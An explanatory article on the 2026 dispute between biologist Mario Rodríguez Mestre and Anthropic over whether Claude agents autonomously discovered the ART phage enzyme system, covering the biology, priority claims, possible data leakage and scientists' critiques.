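# Who Gets Credit When an AI Reports a Discovery: The Dispute Between Mario Rodríguez Mestre and Anthropic over the ART Enzyme System

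## What Anthropic announced and how the dispute began

The AI company Anthropic and Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disagree over who first found ART, an unusual group of genes in viruses that infect bacteria, and to what extent an AI model found it by itself. The dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, a post presenting the find as the work of its model Claude. About 950 AI agents had searched a DNA database for some 21 hours. An AI agent is a copy of a model that receives a goal and carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as code and databases.

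### Phages, reverse transcriptases and CRISPR

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Phages are the most abundant biological entities on the planet, van Beljouw and Li write in *The biology of jumbo phages* (2026). Biologists call a phage "jumbo" when its genome is longer than 200 kilobases (200,000 pairs of DNA letters). Jumbo phages carry an unusually wide range of genes, so they are a reasonable place to look for odd enzymes.

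Cells ordinarily copy DNA into RNA and then read the RNA to build proteins. A reverse transcriptase (RT) works in the opposite direction, making DNA from an RNA template. Laboratories use RTs to turn RNA into DNA, and genome engineers use them too. Bacteria have their own RTs and often use them to defend against viruses, as Constantin notes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report behind Anthropic's announcement, that a bacterium often makes its RT together with a partner protein and non-coding RNA, which is RNA that doesn't encode a protein. The DNA for all of these is in the same place in the genome.

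One such system, DRT2, illustrates how an RT and a neighbouring RNA can work together. *Recent Advances in the Molecular Mechanisms of Bacterial Anti‐Phage Defence Systems*, a review article, describes how Tang and colleagues studied it in the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. DRT2 consists of one RT gene and, just ahead of it, a stretch of DNA for a non-coding RNA. The researchers extracted the enzyme from cells and found the RNA attached to it, along with DNA copies of the RNA. When a phage infected the cells, the number of DNA copies rose sharply. The enzyme repeatedly reaches the end of its template and jumps back to the beginning, producing a long chain of the same sequence. The chain yields an "endless" protein, which sends the cell into dormancy. The RNA has seven folded loops, and when the researchers mutated the regions of four of them, the bacteria lost their protection. The DRT2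 enzyme makes the repeats itself, whereas in ART they are already in the phage's genome, and nobody has yet seen the ART enzyme make anything.

A repeat array is a stretch of DNA in which a similar unit recurs many times at regular intervals. The best-known one belongs to CRISPR, a system that bacteria use to defend themselves from phages by destroying the phages' DNA. The cell turns the short sequences between the repeats into guide RNAs, which lead a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. Biologists learned to supply their own guides so that the enzyme cuts where they choose, and this became the basis of gene editing.

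An array of unknown purpose could be news because earlier biological oddities had proved useful. Early in its post, Anthropic gives the example of CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as an unusual repeat sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria, long before anyone edited a gene with it. The post also cites restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to destroy viral DNA and which launched the biotechnology industry, and Taq polymerase, which copies DNA at high temperatures and made modern DNA copying possible. Taq polymerase comes from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. The post gives no estimate of how many other oddities never proved useful.

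### The three parts of ART

ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases, is a family of systems in jumbo phages. Each system has three parts close together in the virus's DNA.

The first part is the reverse transcriptase, which Claude did not discover. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog review of the early coverage, points out that Anthropic's post acknowledges previous studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic presents only what lies next to it as new.

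The partner gene next to the RT encodes a protein of unknown function. Yoon and colleagues call it a "dedicated" partner, presumably because it goes with this family of RTs in particular.

The third part, the array, is the one that caught an agent's attention. It consists of repeated units of non-coding DNA, each about 200 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) long. Constantin, who took the figure from the technical report, says there are 3 to 21 copies, which makes the array very roughly 600 to 4,200 nucleotides long.

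So far, ART resembles CRISPR only in this regular spacing. CRISPR systems carry *cas* genes near their arrays, and the proteins from those genes do the cutting and handle the guides. No ART system has *cas* genes, so ART is not a type of CRISPR. "CRISPR-like" in the headlines refers to the layout, not to any observed function.

Anthropic is also interested in ART because only a handful of known systems share its set of features, and according to the company all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This resemblance makes ART worth testing for the same abilities but doesn't show that it has them, and Anthropic has not claimed that ART edits genes. In the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) reported the announcement in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* and also warned against concluding from ART's layout that it can edit genes.

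### What the laboratory work showed

After the agents had filed their reports, human scientists at Anthropic did the bench work to find out whether the array does anything. They found that it is active in the limited sense that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), a news site's account, describes a laboratory test in which the short RNAs appeared when a *Staphylococcus* phage infected bacteria. Constantin separates the laboratory tests, which showed the distinct RNAs, from previously published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage, which showed that they made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

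That is a large share of the RNA, given that even an array of 4,200 letters would fill only about 2% of the smallest jumbo phage genome. A phage has little time to take over a cell, so a sequence that makes up so much of its RNA so early is probably useful to it, though its abundance doesn't show what it does.

The result is also easy to overinterpret, because two kinds of copying are involved. The scientists observed copying from DNA to RNA, which is the ordinary direction and one for which cells have other enzymes. A reverse transcriptase (RT) would then copy RNA into DNA, but there is no evidence yet of that step. Yoon and colleagues write in their report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that they "have not shown that the RT is active". They also have not shown that the enzyme, if active, acts on the short RNAs from the array.

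In their abstract, Yoon and colleagues write that the findings suggest "an RT system directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". An RNA could direct an RT in at least two ways. It could be the template that the enzyme copies, as in DRT2, or a guide that leads the enzyme to a target, as in CRISPR. A guide would interest gene editors far more. The published evidence is consistent with both, and also with the RNAs and the enzyme having little to do with each other. An experiment like the one on DRT2, in which the researchers pulled out the enzyme and looked at what was attached to it, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

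Bacteria use RTs to fight phages, but the ART genes belong to the phage. The system might help the phage against its host's defences, against rival phages in the same cell, or with something unrelated to defence. Yoon and colleagues call the system's function in the phage "currently unknown". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that its "biotechnological utility (if any)" is not yet clear. According to 张, the company thinks lab experiments must still establish what the short RNAs target, what the partner protein does, and how the whole system is regulated before anyone can say whether ART could become a tool.

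### From the announcement to the dispute

Anthropic formed its biology research group in the spring of 2026 and began running a laboratory at about the same time, without telling the public. On 18 September, the technology news site TechCrunch reported that the company had confirmed it was operating a "wet" laboratory, for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic declined to give details of the work, according to Bot Mutiny.

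Five days later, on 23 September, Anthropic published the post and the technical report together. The report has six authors, all of whom work for Anthropic. The company called it a preprint, which is a paper made public before peer review, although at this stage it was available only from Anthropic. Amodei announced a "Claude-led discovery" on X. Reuters covered the news more cautiously, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran on 24 September as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026).

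Mestre's objection appeared on 27 September in a New York Times story by the science journalist Carl Zimmer. The Irish Times covered it the next day in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre says that ART is the same system his group had been studying since 2022 under the name "jumbotrons". He says the group had discussed this unpublished work with Claude, so the model may not have reached the result by itself. Anthropic says that Claude found ART with only high-level direction from the company's scientists, that the company knows of no earlier published description, and that Claude was not trained on what users write to it.

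Priority is recognition as the first to have made a finding. Prior work is earlier work on the same matter, whether published or unpublished. Mestre's prior work was unpublished. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a 28 September report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, makes clear that his team had not yet released its findings. Anthropic's statement is about published prior work, so the Copenhagen group could have seen the system years earlier and Anthropic could still be right that nobody had described it in print. Much of the public argument has treated these as one question. Whether anything passed from Mestre's conversations into Claude's search is a third, separate question.

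CNN covered the story on 8 October. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) put Amodei's phrase in quotation marks and described the find simply as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's emailed request for comment, according to Recul, so its statement to the New York Times remained its main public answer to Mestre.

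On 11 October the paper appeared on bioRxiv, where biologists post manuscripts before peer review. Its bioRxiv identifier contains the date 5 October, so the authors had probably submitted it before CNN's story came out. The posting gave ART a dated entry where other biologists look for new results, in addition to the file on Anthropic's website.

Mestre gave a longer account on 16 October in an interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, whose headline describes him as sceptical of the label "autonomous discovery". The agency dates Anthropic's announcement to 24 September, a day after the date on the post. It quotes only Mestre for the Copenhagen side, includes no statement from the university, and describes the group's findings as still not public. Other biologists could read Anthropic's report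 and look for faults in it, but from Copenhagen they had only what Mestre had told reporters.

Anthropic published another biology post on 20 October, about proteins that Claude had designed to bind scorpion neurotoxins. Anthropic last modified the ART page on 28 October. The page still has its original headline, in which Claude "discovers" the system. In its one-line description of the page for search engines, Anthropic writes that the agents "found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown".

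## Mestre's case: the same finding, made earlier and discussed with Claude

Mestre's case rests on his group's unpublished work on the "jumbotrons" and on what the group told Claude about it.

### What the group says it found

Mestre says he first encountered the enzymes in 2022, but he gave a later and vaguer date for the repeats. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," he told the New York Times in late September 2026, as Bot Mutiny quotes him. By his account, then, the group knew of the repeats by September 2025.

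Press reports tended to merge the two dates. *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), a news report in Argentina's Perfil, mentioned researchers who say they have studied "those same structures" since 2022. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, published by the Spanish news site elDiario.es, Martínez Ron (2026) reported Mestre's position that he described the system in 2022. Biologists usually take "described" to mean described in print, but the group has published nothing on the system.

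Anthropic presents only the array and the partner gene as new, so a 2022 record that covered only the enzyme would not show that the Copenhagen group found the disputed part first. The date the group saw the repeats matters more. That date is later, but still about half a year before Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring of 2026. If Mestre is right about it, his group saw the array well before Claude did.

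He gave the fullest version of his argument in October, in the interview with the Turkish state news agency. The Turkish newspaper Sabah also published it as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026). He says there that ART and the jumbotrons are the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar protein families. A protein family is a set of proteins that resemble each other because they descend from a common ancestor. Two laboratories could each find something new by studying members of one family in unrelated viruses, but if both the genes and the viruses are the same, the laboratories have made the same finding.

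### What the group shared with Claude

According to Anadolu Ajansı, Mestre told the Times that his group had regularly used Anthropic's models in its research for three years, which means since about the autumn of 2023. Bot Mutiny reports that the group used them to write code and draft manuscripts, and that it shared unpublished information with Claude, which Mestre says included important findings about the enzyme. In the October interview, he said he had used Claude heavily, including to run scientific analyses and discuss unpublished work.

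Both the code and the drafts could have revealed a lot about the project. A script that looks for reverse transcriptases next to repeats contains its central idea, even if nobody tells Claude what the script is for. A manuscript draft lays out the finding and the argument for it in full.

Mestre says the group also used connectors, which let Claude read a user's other services. Through them Claude had access to parts of his research environment, including the group's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the Google Drive that held its projects. Claude could therefore have opened files that nobody had pasted into a chat, but Sabah doesn't specify which files it opened. Reading a file to answer a question is also a different process from training a later model on it.

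The order of events makes a leak possible. According to Mestre, his group was already using Claude when it learned of the repeats, and it knew of them before Anthropic's biology group existed. But neither Bot Mutiny nor Anadolu Ajansı dates any conversation that mentioned the repeats. Such a conversation would matter more than three years of general use.

### Three claims that need different evidence

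Mestre's objection combines three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- His group saw the system before Anthropic did. The evidence for this is in the group's own records, and Claude need not come into it at all.
- The group's information may have reached the model and helped it. Anthropic holds most of the relevant evidence, namely what it trained Claude on and what the agents could read during the search.
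- "Autonomous discovery" is the wrong description. This depends on how people set up the search. Mestre argues that they gave Claude a narrow problem and data that experts had already processed, and he would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had learned nothing from him.

Mestre seems to care most about the possible leak. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he said that biologists already knew of the system, and that the real issue is whether the model reached its result by its own reasoning or partly with guidance from his group's work. He worries that information from the research went into training later versions of Claude, and thinks it is important to raise the possibility.

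His best evidence for priority does little to support the claim of a leak. Biologists deposit phage genomes in public databases, and two groups that search the same genomes for unusual reverse transcriptases should expect to find some of the same genes. So even if the genes and viruses turn out to be identical, the match is roughly what one would expect with or without a leak. It would show that the two findings were the same, and the dates would then show who made it first.

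Mestre said in October that he couldn't be certain whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished research. In the remarks these outlets quote, he doesn't accuse anyone at Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. His worry about training doesn't depend on anyone having done so, since a company could train a model on many conversations without any employee having heard of jumbotrons. The headlines were less cautious. Sabah used the phrase "stolen scientific discovery", and Martínez Ron's article ran under a headline in which Mestre suspects that AI has stolen his ideas.

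### His decision to stop using Claude

Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude on user transcripts and said its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre decided to stop using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Two days later, elDiario.es quoted him in its headline as recommending that people look for alternatives.

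Giving up a tool that the group has used for three years is a real sacrifice, so the decision is good evidence that Mestre takes the risk seriously, but it is not further evidence of a leak. Someone who thought a leak fairly unlikely might still make the same choice, because a group that loses priority on an unpublished finding can't get it back, while other tools can write code. How much the switch protects the group depends on the replacement. Another company's chatbot would require the same kind of trust, whereas a model running on the university's own computers would keep the drafts there. Mestre has also called for researchers to have much clearer control over their data.

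### Support from other scientists

The most direct outside support came from Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco. "Many of us know about these systems," he told the Times, as Bot Mutiny reports.

Shipman's remark makes Mestre's account more believable. If specialists already knew about ART, it is not surprising that a group in Copenhagen had been working on it for years without publishing. But the remark is only one sentence, and "these systems" could mean the enzymes alone or the enzymes together with their repeats. Only the second reading contradicts Anthropic's account of what was new.

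The remark also weakens other parts of Mestre's case. If many people knew about the repeats, his group may not have been the first to notice them. And if several groups spotted the pattern independently, a large automated search could plausibly have spotted it too, which makes a leak from Copenhagen less necessary as an explanation. But some of those other scientists may also have discussed the system with Claude, so Shipman's remark doesn't rule out that private conversations helped the model, though it makes it harder to tell whose conversations they were.

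In Spain, Mestre's home country, the reaction was more about the risk to researchers in general. Martínez Ron reported that the scientific community was in shock and calling for measures. This shows that other scientists find the scenario plausible enough to worry about their own unpublished work. Their reaction is little evidence of who saw ART first, unless some of them had seen the group's results before 23 September 2026. Anyone who had read a draft or heard a talk on jumbotrons could be a useful witness, particularly someone from outside the group.

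### What dated evidence would show

Mestre says the genes are the same. He may well be right, and he is in a good position to know, but for now only he and his colleagues can check this by comparing the two findings.

A preprint from the group would fix part of this. Every genome in a public database has an identifier, so biologists could check how much the group's list of phages and genes overlaps with Anthropic's. But a preprint wouldn't show when the group made its finding, because the group has been able to read Anthropic's report since 23 September. The group would also need to release older records, preferably ones whose dates it could not have set itself.

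The group probably has such records. Slack timestamps each message and Google Drive keeps earlier versions of documents, so the services Mestre connected to Claude could also help him prove priority. An emailed draft would be enough if the recipient worked elsewhere and still had it. A conference abstract or grant application would be stronger evidence, since another organisation would have received it at the time. Dates in a code repository are weaker evidence because programmers can set them themselves.

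Mestre's conversations with Claude may be the most useful records because Anthropic's servers set the dates on them. The company could hardly dispute a chat from the summer of 2025 in which he asked about repeats next to a jumbo phage enzyme. He would need to save his chat history before closing his account.

The contents of the records matter as much as their age. If the early ones mention only the enzymes, they show that the group was working in the right area, but not that it had found what Anthropic presents as new. Records of the array of repeats beside the enzyme would cover the feature that made ART newsworthy, and if they also included the partner gene, the group would have had all three parts. Such records still wouldn't show that the group knew about the short RNAs, since a group could know about the array for years without knowing that a phage copies it into RNA.

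Publishing all this would give away results the group still hopes to publish properly. The group could instead show the records in confidence to someone both sides trust, such as a biologist with no stake in either group. That person would report only whether the genes match and the date of the oldest record of the repeats.

The same records would help test whether there was a leak, though less conclusively. The test depends on whether the group first gave Claude information about the repeats, in a chat or through a connector, before Anthropic finished collecting the training data for the model that ran the search. If the group shared it only afterward, training on it can't explain the result. If the group shared it earlier, training remains a possible explanation, and only Anthropic's own records could show whether the model was trained on it.

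## Anthropic's case: an independent search and no published predecessor

Anthropic answered Mestre with a short statement. The company said it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system" and that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts". It also said its molecular biologists can't see those transcripts. Bot Mutiny doesn't name the recipient, but quotes the statement directly after remarks that Mestre and Shipman made to the New York Times, so Anthropic almost certainly gave it to that newspaper.

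In the sentence about training, Anthropic denies that the model learned of jumbotrons from users' chats. In the sentence about access, it denies that its biologists read about them there and steered the search accordingly. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had built "a single team" to do everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. If the statement refers to that team, the people who trained the model in biology couldn't read Mestre's chats either.

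### How the agents came to the repeats

Anthropic can also point to a record of how the search led from the starting instruction to the find. According to Constantin, its scientists gave Claude a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar protein sequences. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for humans to read.

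An agent found ART on a side path in this search, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual RT. It wrote that it could see a tandem repeat array "by eye" and, according to Recul, called the DNA "spectacular". Before writing up the find, the agent counted the repeats, checked them against known systems and looked for earlier papers.

Yoon and colleagues cite the session transcripts (logs of the agents' work) as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA. They also attribute the behaviour to particular signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. If the model responds to repeats in general, it could have noticed an array beside a jumbo phage enzyme without any knowledge of jumbotrons. That is a fairly good innocent explanation, but it doesn't explain why the agent was looking beside that enzyme.

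Yoon and colleagues also explain how biologists could have catalogued the enzyme and missed its neighbours. The usual software pipelines start from the parts of a known system, retrieve related sequences and sort them by features that the researchers chose in advance, so they miss anything outside those features. The ART array encodes no protein, so a survey of proteins could list the enzyme and miss the DNA beside it.

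The same passage also gives Mestre some support. Yoon and colleagues write that even systematic surveys end with experts inspecting the sequences, because a person can spot an oddity that nobody programmed the software to look for. A group that had been studying these enzymes since 2022 would have had good reason to look at the DNA around them. Most people could plausibly have missed the array because of the software's limits, but those limits don't make it likely that specialists in this enzyme missed it too.

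### What the company claims as new

*An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026), a column for the news site PJ Media, quotes the novelty claim from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic concedes that previous studies had identified the RT, but writes that "Claude appears to be the first to notice the system's defining features". Those features are the array and the partner gene's protein, which Anthropic calls an accessory protein of unknown function.

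In the abstract of the technical report, Yoon and colleagues call ART "a novel family of jumbo-phage RTs" coupled with the array and the partner gene. This seems to be a broader claim than the one in the announcement, which says that earlier studies had already found the enzyme. Both can be true if "family" means a newly defined group, since biologists may have had some of the sequences on file without separating them from other RTs. But someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the enzymes were new as well.

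"First to notice" is the claim most vulnerable to Mestre's objection, because a person can notice something without publishing it. If his records show that his group saw the array in 2025, Claude was not the first to notice it, though the word "appears" makes the mistake more forgivable. The later statement, about published work, would still be true. Anthropic therefore defended a narrower claim than the one it had announced four days before Mestre's objection appeared. It may have done so deliberately, or it may simply have been answering a reporter's question.

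### A similar system from Stanford

Anthropic has acknowledged one related earlier finding. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had found a system "in some ways similar to the one Claude found", according to Bot Mutiny, which took the remark from TechCrunch. Bot Mutiny does not name the researchers or their paper, and it remains unclear which system he meant.

Nothing in Amodei's quoted words points to DRT2, a bacterial defence system in which an RT copies a neighbouring non-coding RNA into a long chain of repeats. *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA* (Wilkinson, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that these repeats form a working gene for a toxic protein, complete with the promoter that switches it on. The RT, the neighbouring non-coding RNA and the tandem repeats would certainly count as "in some ways similar", and the paper lists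 two Stanford departments among its affiliations. But most of the affiliations are in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so "a Stanford team" would be an odd way to describe the researchers.

Whichever system Amodei meant, the comparison probably doesn't damage Anthropic's novelty claim. A system can resemble ART without having both the array in the phage's genome and the partner gene. If the Stanford system had both, Amodei probably wouldn't have volunteered the comparison, and the company's statement about published work would be hard to defend if the Stanford team had published. The remark also counts slightly in the company's favour, because it shows that Amodei was willing to mention related work by others.

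### Feng Zhang's comment

Anthropic showed the preprint to at least one outside expert, Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing. He called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it "merits further investigation". His comment appeared in the announcement, so he must have read the preprint before its release. According to 张's fuller paraphrase in Chinese, Zhang considered the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to a biological discovery and thought that RNA repeat arrays linked to RTs deserve closer study.

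Zhang was unusually well qualified to read it. He is the last author on the DRT2 paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, so he had worked on an RT, a neighbouring non-coding RNA and tandem repeats two years earlier. He would probably have recognised ART if a well-known paper had already described it. He mentions no such paper in the remarks Anthropic and the press quoted, which gives the company's claim about the literature some independent support.

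The support from Zhang is modest. A finding can be "intriguing" whether or not another laboratory made it earlier. Anthropic also chose which of his words to print, whereas in peer review a journal's editor picks the reviewers and the authors have to answer their criticisms. However well Zhang knows the literature, he could have known about the unpublished work on jumbotrons only if somebody had told him. His reported description of agents "contributing" to a discovery is also more restrained than Anthropic's claim in the post that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system.

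### From the announcement to the October preprint

The web announcement, the September technical report and the October preprint on bioRxiv differ in how they treat earlier work.

The announcement, written for general readers, mentions "previous studies" that identified the RT but doesn't name them. In the technical report, Yoon and colleagues use numbered references, the norm in biology, to cite earlier work on mining sequence databases, on AI agents in research and on bacterial RTs that operate with a partner protein and non-coding RNAs. So they don't present the combination of an RT, a partner and an RNA as new in itself. The long array, together with this particular partner, sets ART apart.

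The October preprint has the same title as the September report, which claims that autonomous agents "discover" the RTs, and Recul describes the same survey of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The preprint's bioRxiv identifier is dated 5 October, eight days after Mestre's objection appeared in the New York Times, so the company's scientists had time to add a sentence about him. Authors sometimes mention another group's unpublished results as a "personal communication", with that group's permission. The company's scientists could also have noted that a group in Copenhagen reported seeing the same system, without conceding that the group was right. Recul covers the preprint and Mestre's complaint in one article and reports no such acknowledgement, but this is only weak evidence that there is none, because Recul doesn't go through the preprint's references.

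After a month of argument, Anthropic still writes in the opening paragraph of its web page that Claude "discovered a novel enzyme system", "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company edited the page on 28 October, after Mestre objected, but left those words unchanged.

Other scientists have begun to cite the work. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), an October paper by Google employees and visiting faculty, cites the bioRxiv preprint. Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target. The paper lists the preprint directly after three papers on AI systems for research, including Google's own Co-Scientist. The Copenhagen group had published nothing on jumbotrons that the Google team could also have cited.

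### A published predecessor and an unpublished one

The agent's literature search was a sensible check, but it could have missed an earlier paper. ART had no agreed name before September 2026, and an earlier paper might have shown the repeats in a supplementary figure or called them something else. The claim "not aware of any previously published work" allows for that possibility, so it is easier to defend than "there is none".

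Still, the claim is probably right. Specialists who doubted the announcement could have refuted it by naming an earlier paper, but neither Mestre nor Shipman does so in the remarks that Bot Mutiny and Recul quote. Shipman's comment that many people know about these systems would be a much stronger objection with a citation.

Mestre's doctoral dissertation could complicate Anthropic's claim that the finding had no published predecessor. Recul reports that he used Claude extensively while completing his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, and kept drafts of the dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. Universities often make finished dissertations public. If his described the array and was public before 23 September, it would be a published predecessor even without appearing in a journal. However, Recul calls the doctoral work unpublished, so on present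 evidence it doesn't contradict Anthropic.

Anthropic's statement about published work is a good answer to the charge that its scientists failed to read the literature, and it matters for formal credit, which normally goes to whoever publishes first. But Mestre isn't complaining that Anthropic overlooked a paper, and a literature search can't settle whether his group had the system first or told Claude about it. Neither the statement nor Anthropic's denials about training and access give any reason to doubt Mestre's dates.

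### What Anthropic has and has not disclosed

Anthropic has published the size of the database, the number of agent sessions, some of what the agent wrote when it saw the repeats, and an analysis of the model's internal signals. It has said much less about how it knows that nothing came from Copenhagen. The quoted parts of its statement don't describe what the company checked before denying that it had trained Claude on user transcripts, or mention documents that Claude read through connectors. Outsiders can examine the DNA to test the claim that ART has an array, but they have to rely on the company's account of the training data.

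The quoted parts also don't indicate whether anyone at Anthropic had spoken to Mestre or offered to compare the two sets of genes. A comparison would take little effort, and the company could propose one without admitting anything about its training data.

Judging by their titles, none of the other research pages that Anthropic links from the ART post is a reply to Mestre. On 16 October, eight days after CNN's article, Recul was still reporting that the company had not answered CNN's email. This is weak evidence, since companies ignore reporters for many reasons, but it does mean that Anthropic passed up a chance to respond to the more specific version of events Mestre gave CNN, which included details about dissertation drafts and a private Claude account.

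## The view that a pattern without a known function is not yet a discovery

Some biologists object to Anthropic's announcement because nobody knows what ART does. They think that spotting the system, whoever did it first, doesn't yet amount to a discovery.

Lucas Harrington, a biologist who co-founded the CRISPR company Mammoth Biosciences, made the best-known version of this objection in a post on X. In his view, spotting an odd group of genes beside some repeats tends to be the "easy part", and a biologist makes the real discovery by working out its function. The post went viral, and the chair and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed it, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*. The endorsement added nothing to Harrington's argument, but a drug company has a practical reason to agree with him, since it can't do much with a system whose function is unknown.

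Harrington's test applies to Mestre's Copenhagen group as much as to Anthropic. If noticing the repeats isn't a discovery, the group hadn't made one either, unless its unpublished work also explains what the repeats do. The test may also explain why nobody had published. Specialists who regard the pattern as the easy part might note an odd array but wait to publish until they had worked out its function. That would fit Shipman's remark that many people know about these systems. If so, Anthropic would have published first partly because it did so at a stage when other groups would have kept working.

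Harrington also suggested that AI companies set the bar high now, so that everyone appreciates how important it is when an AI discovers a fundamentally new biological mechanism. This is sensible, because a company that has already used "discovers" for an array of unknown purpose has no stronger word left for when an agent works out what such an array does.

### MIT Technology Review and the scientists CNN consulted

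James O'Donnell took up Harrington's argument on 28 September in an MIT Technology Review article, "When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?" The version in MIT Technology Review Japan, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), asks readers to imagine looking through a library of millions of DNA sequences. A biologist might find a strange sequence that encodes an interesting enzyme, then work out what the enzyme does, and then learn to make it do something useful. Anthropic's agents did none of these things, and O'Donnell thinks the company's comparison with CRISPR made their find sound far more remarkable than it was.

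He concludes that the agents helped with laboratory grunt work and that this is not a discovery. More broadly, he objects that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools for scientists, like microscopes or supercomputers. He argues that once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, the debate has only two possible answers, breakthrough or bust. That seems right, but his own conclusion is one of those two answers.

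The comparison with a microscope is also incomplete, because a microscope doesn't choose what to look at. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change here, since the agent started from broad instructions and chose which parts of the data to focus on. But Recul reports that Sudre also thinks most of the work lies in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

Aaron Engelhart, an associate professor at the University of Minnesota, called the results preliminary. He told CNN that they "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening". The missing mechanism is the more serious gap. A discovery in basic biology need not involve gene editing, since most enzymes do not edit genes, though pointing out its absence is a fair reply to anyone who took the CRISPR comparison as a promise.

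### What would turn the pattern into a mechanism

Biologists would at least want to know whether ART's reverse transcriptase works, what it makes, what effect this has on the phage or its host, and what the repeats are for.

Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme was active, but researchers at the synthetic biology company Ginkgo Bioworks have since shown that several of the predicted ART enzymes are. Keith Robison, who works at Ginkgo, announced the result on 18 November 2026 in *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist*, a post on his blog Omics! Omics!. The researchers used Ginkgo's Cloud Lab, a service in which customers send in sequences and get back data. The experiment cost $14,000 at catalogue prices, much of it for DNA synthesis. Robison was also advertising the service, and stressed that anyone could have ordered the same tests.

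Ginkgo summarises the result as "ART proteins are active on their cognate arrays", where "cognate" means that the enzyme and the array belong together. The result makes it more plausible that the enzyme uses RNA from the array as a template. It doesn't settle the question, because Cloud Lab makes its proteins and RNA outside living cells, and a reverse transcriptase in a test tube will often copy RNA it would never come into contact with in nature. Someone still has to look for the DNA product in phage-infected bacteria.

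Research on DRT9, an antiviral system that uses a bacterial reverse transcriptase, shows what a fuller answer looks like. *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, by Tang, Žedaveinytė, Burman and colleagues, identifies the product as poly-dA, a strand of DNA that repeats the letter A. Using cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, the researchers saw that six copies of the basic unit assemble around non-coding RNA, which serves as both scaffold and template. The enzyme probably starts each strand on one of its own amino acids, so the DNA is bonded to the protein. The researchers also found that phage molecules trigger the synthesis and host molecules hold it back. Biologists have no comparable account of ART's product, structure or trigger.

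Guessing the product from the type of enzyme is risky. The main finding of *Antiviral reverse transcriptase–primase synthesizes protein-templated DNA* is that DRT7, another bacterial defence system, makes DNA using a protein as the template, although its reverse transcriptase would be expected to copy RNA. The paper also covers the third requirement, an effect on infection. DRT7 protects bacteria against a broad range of phages through abortive infection, in which an infected cell shuts down or dies before the phage can spread. A phage protein can trigger this response.

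An effect will probably be harder to demonstrate for ART than for a bacterial defence system. Researchers can test a defence system by putting its genes into unprotected bacteria, adding phages and counting the survivors. The ART genes belong to the phage, so the equivalent test is to delete them and see whether the phage infects less well. Some jumbo phages enclose their DNA in a protein shell that keeps out the usual gene-editing enzymes, which makes deletions difficult. The deletion might also have no visible effect if ART matters only in certain hosts, or only when a rival phage is present.

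The closest model for the repeats is DRT10, which makes DNA consisting of tandem repeats. According to *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, the sequence and structure of its non-coding RNA determine how the enzyme adds each repeat. Researchers could run a comparable experiment on ART by altering or removing units of the array and checking whether the product or the infection changes. It would also help to know why some arrays have 3 units and others 21.

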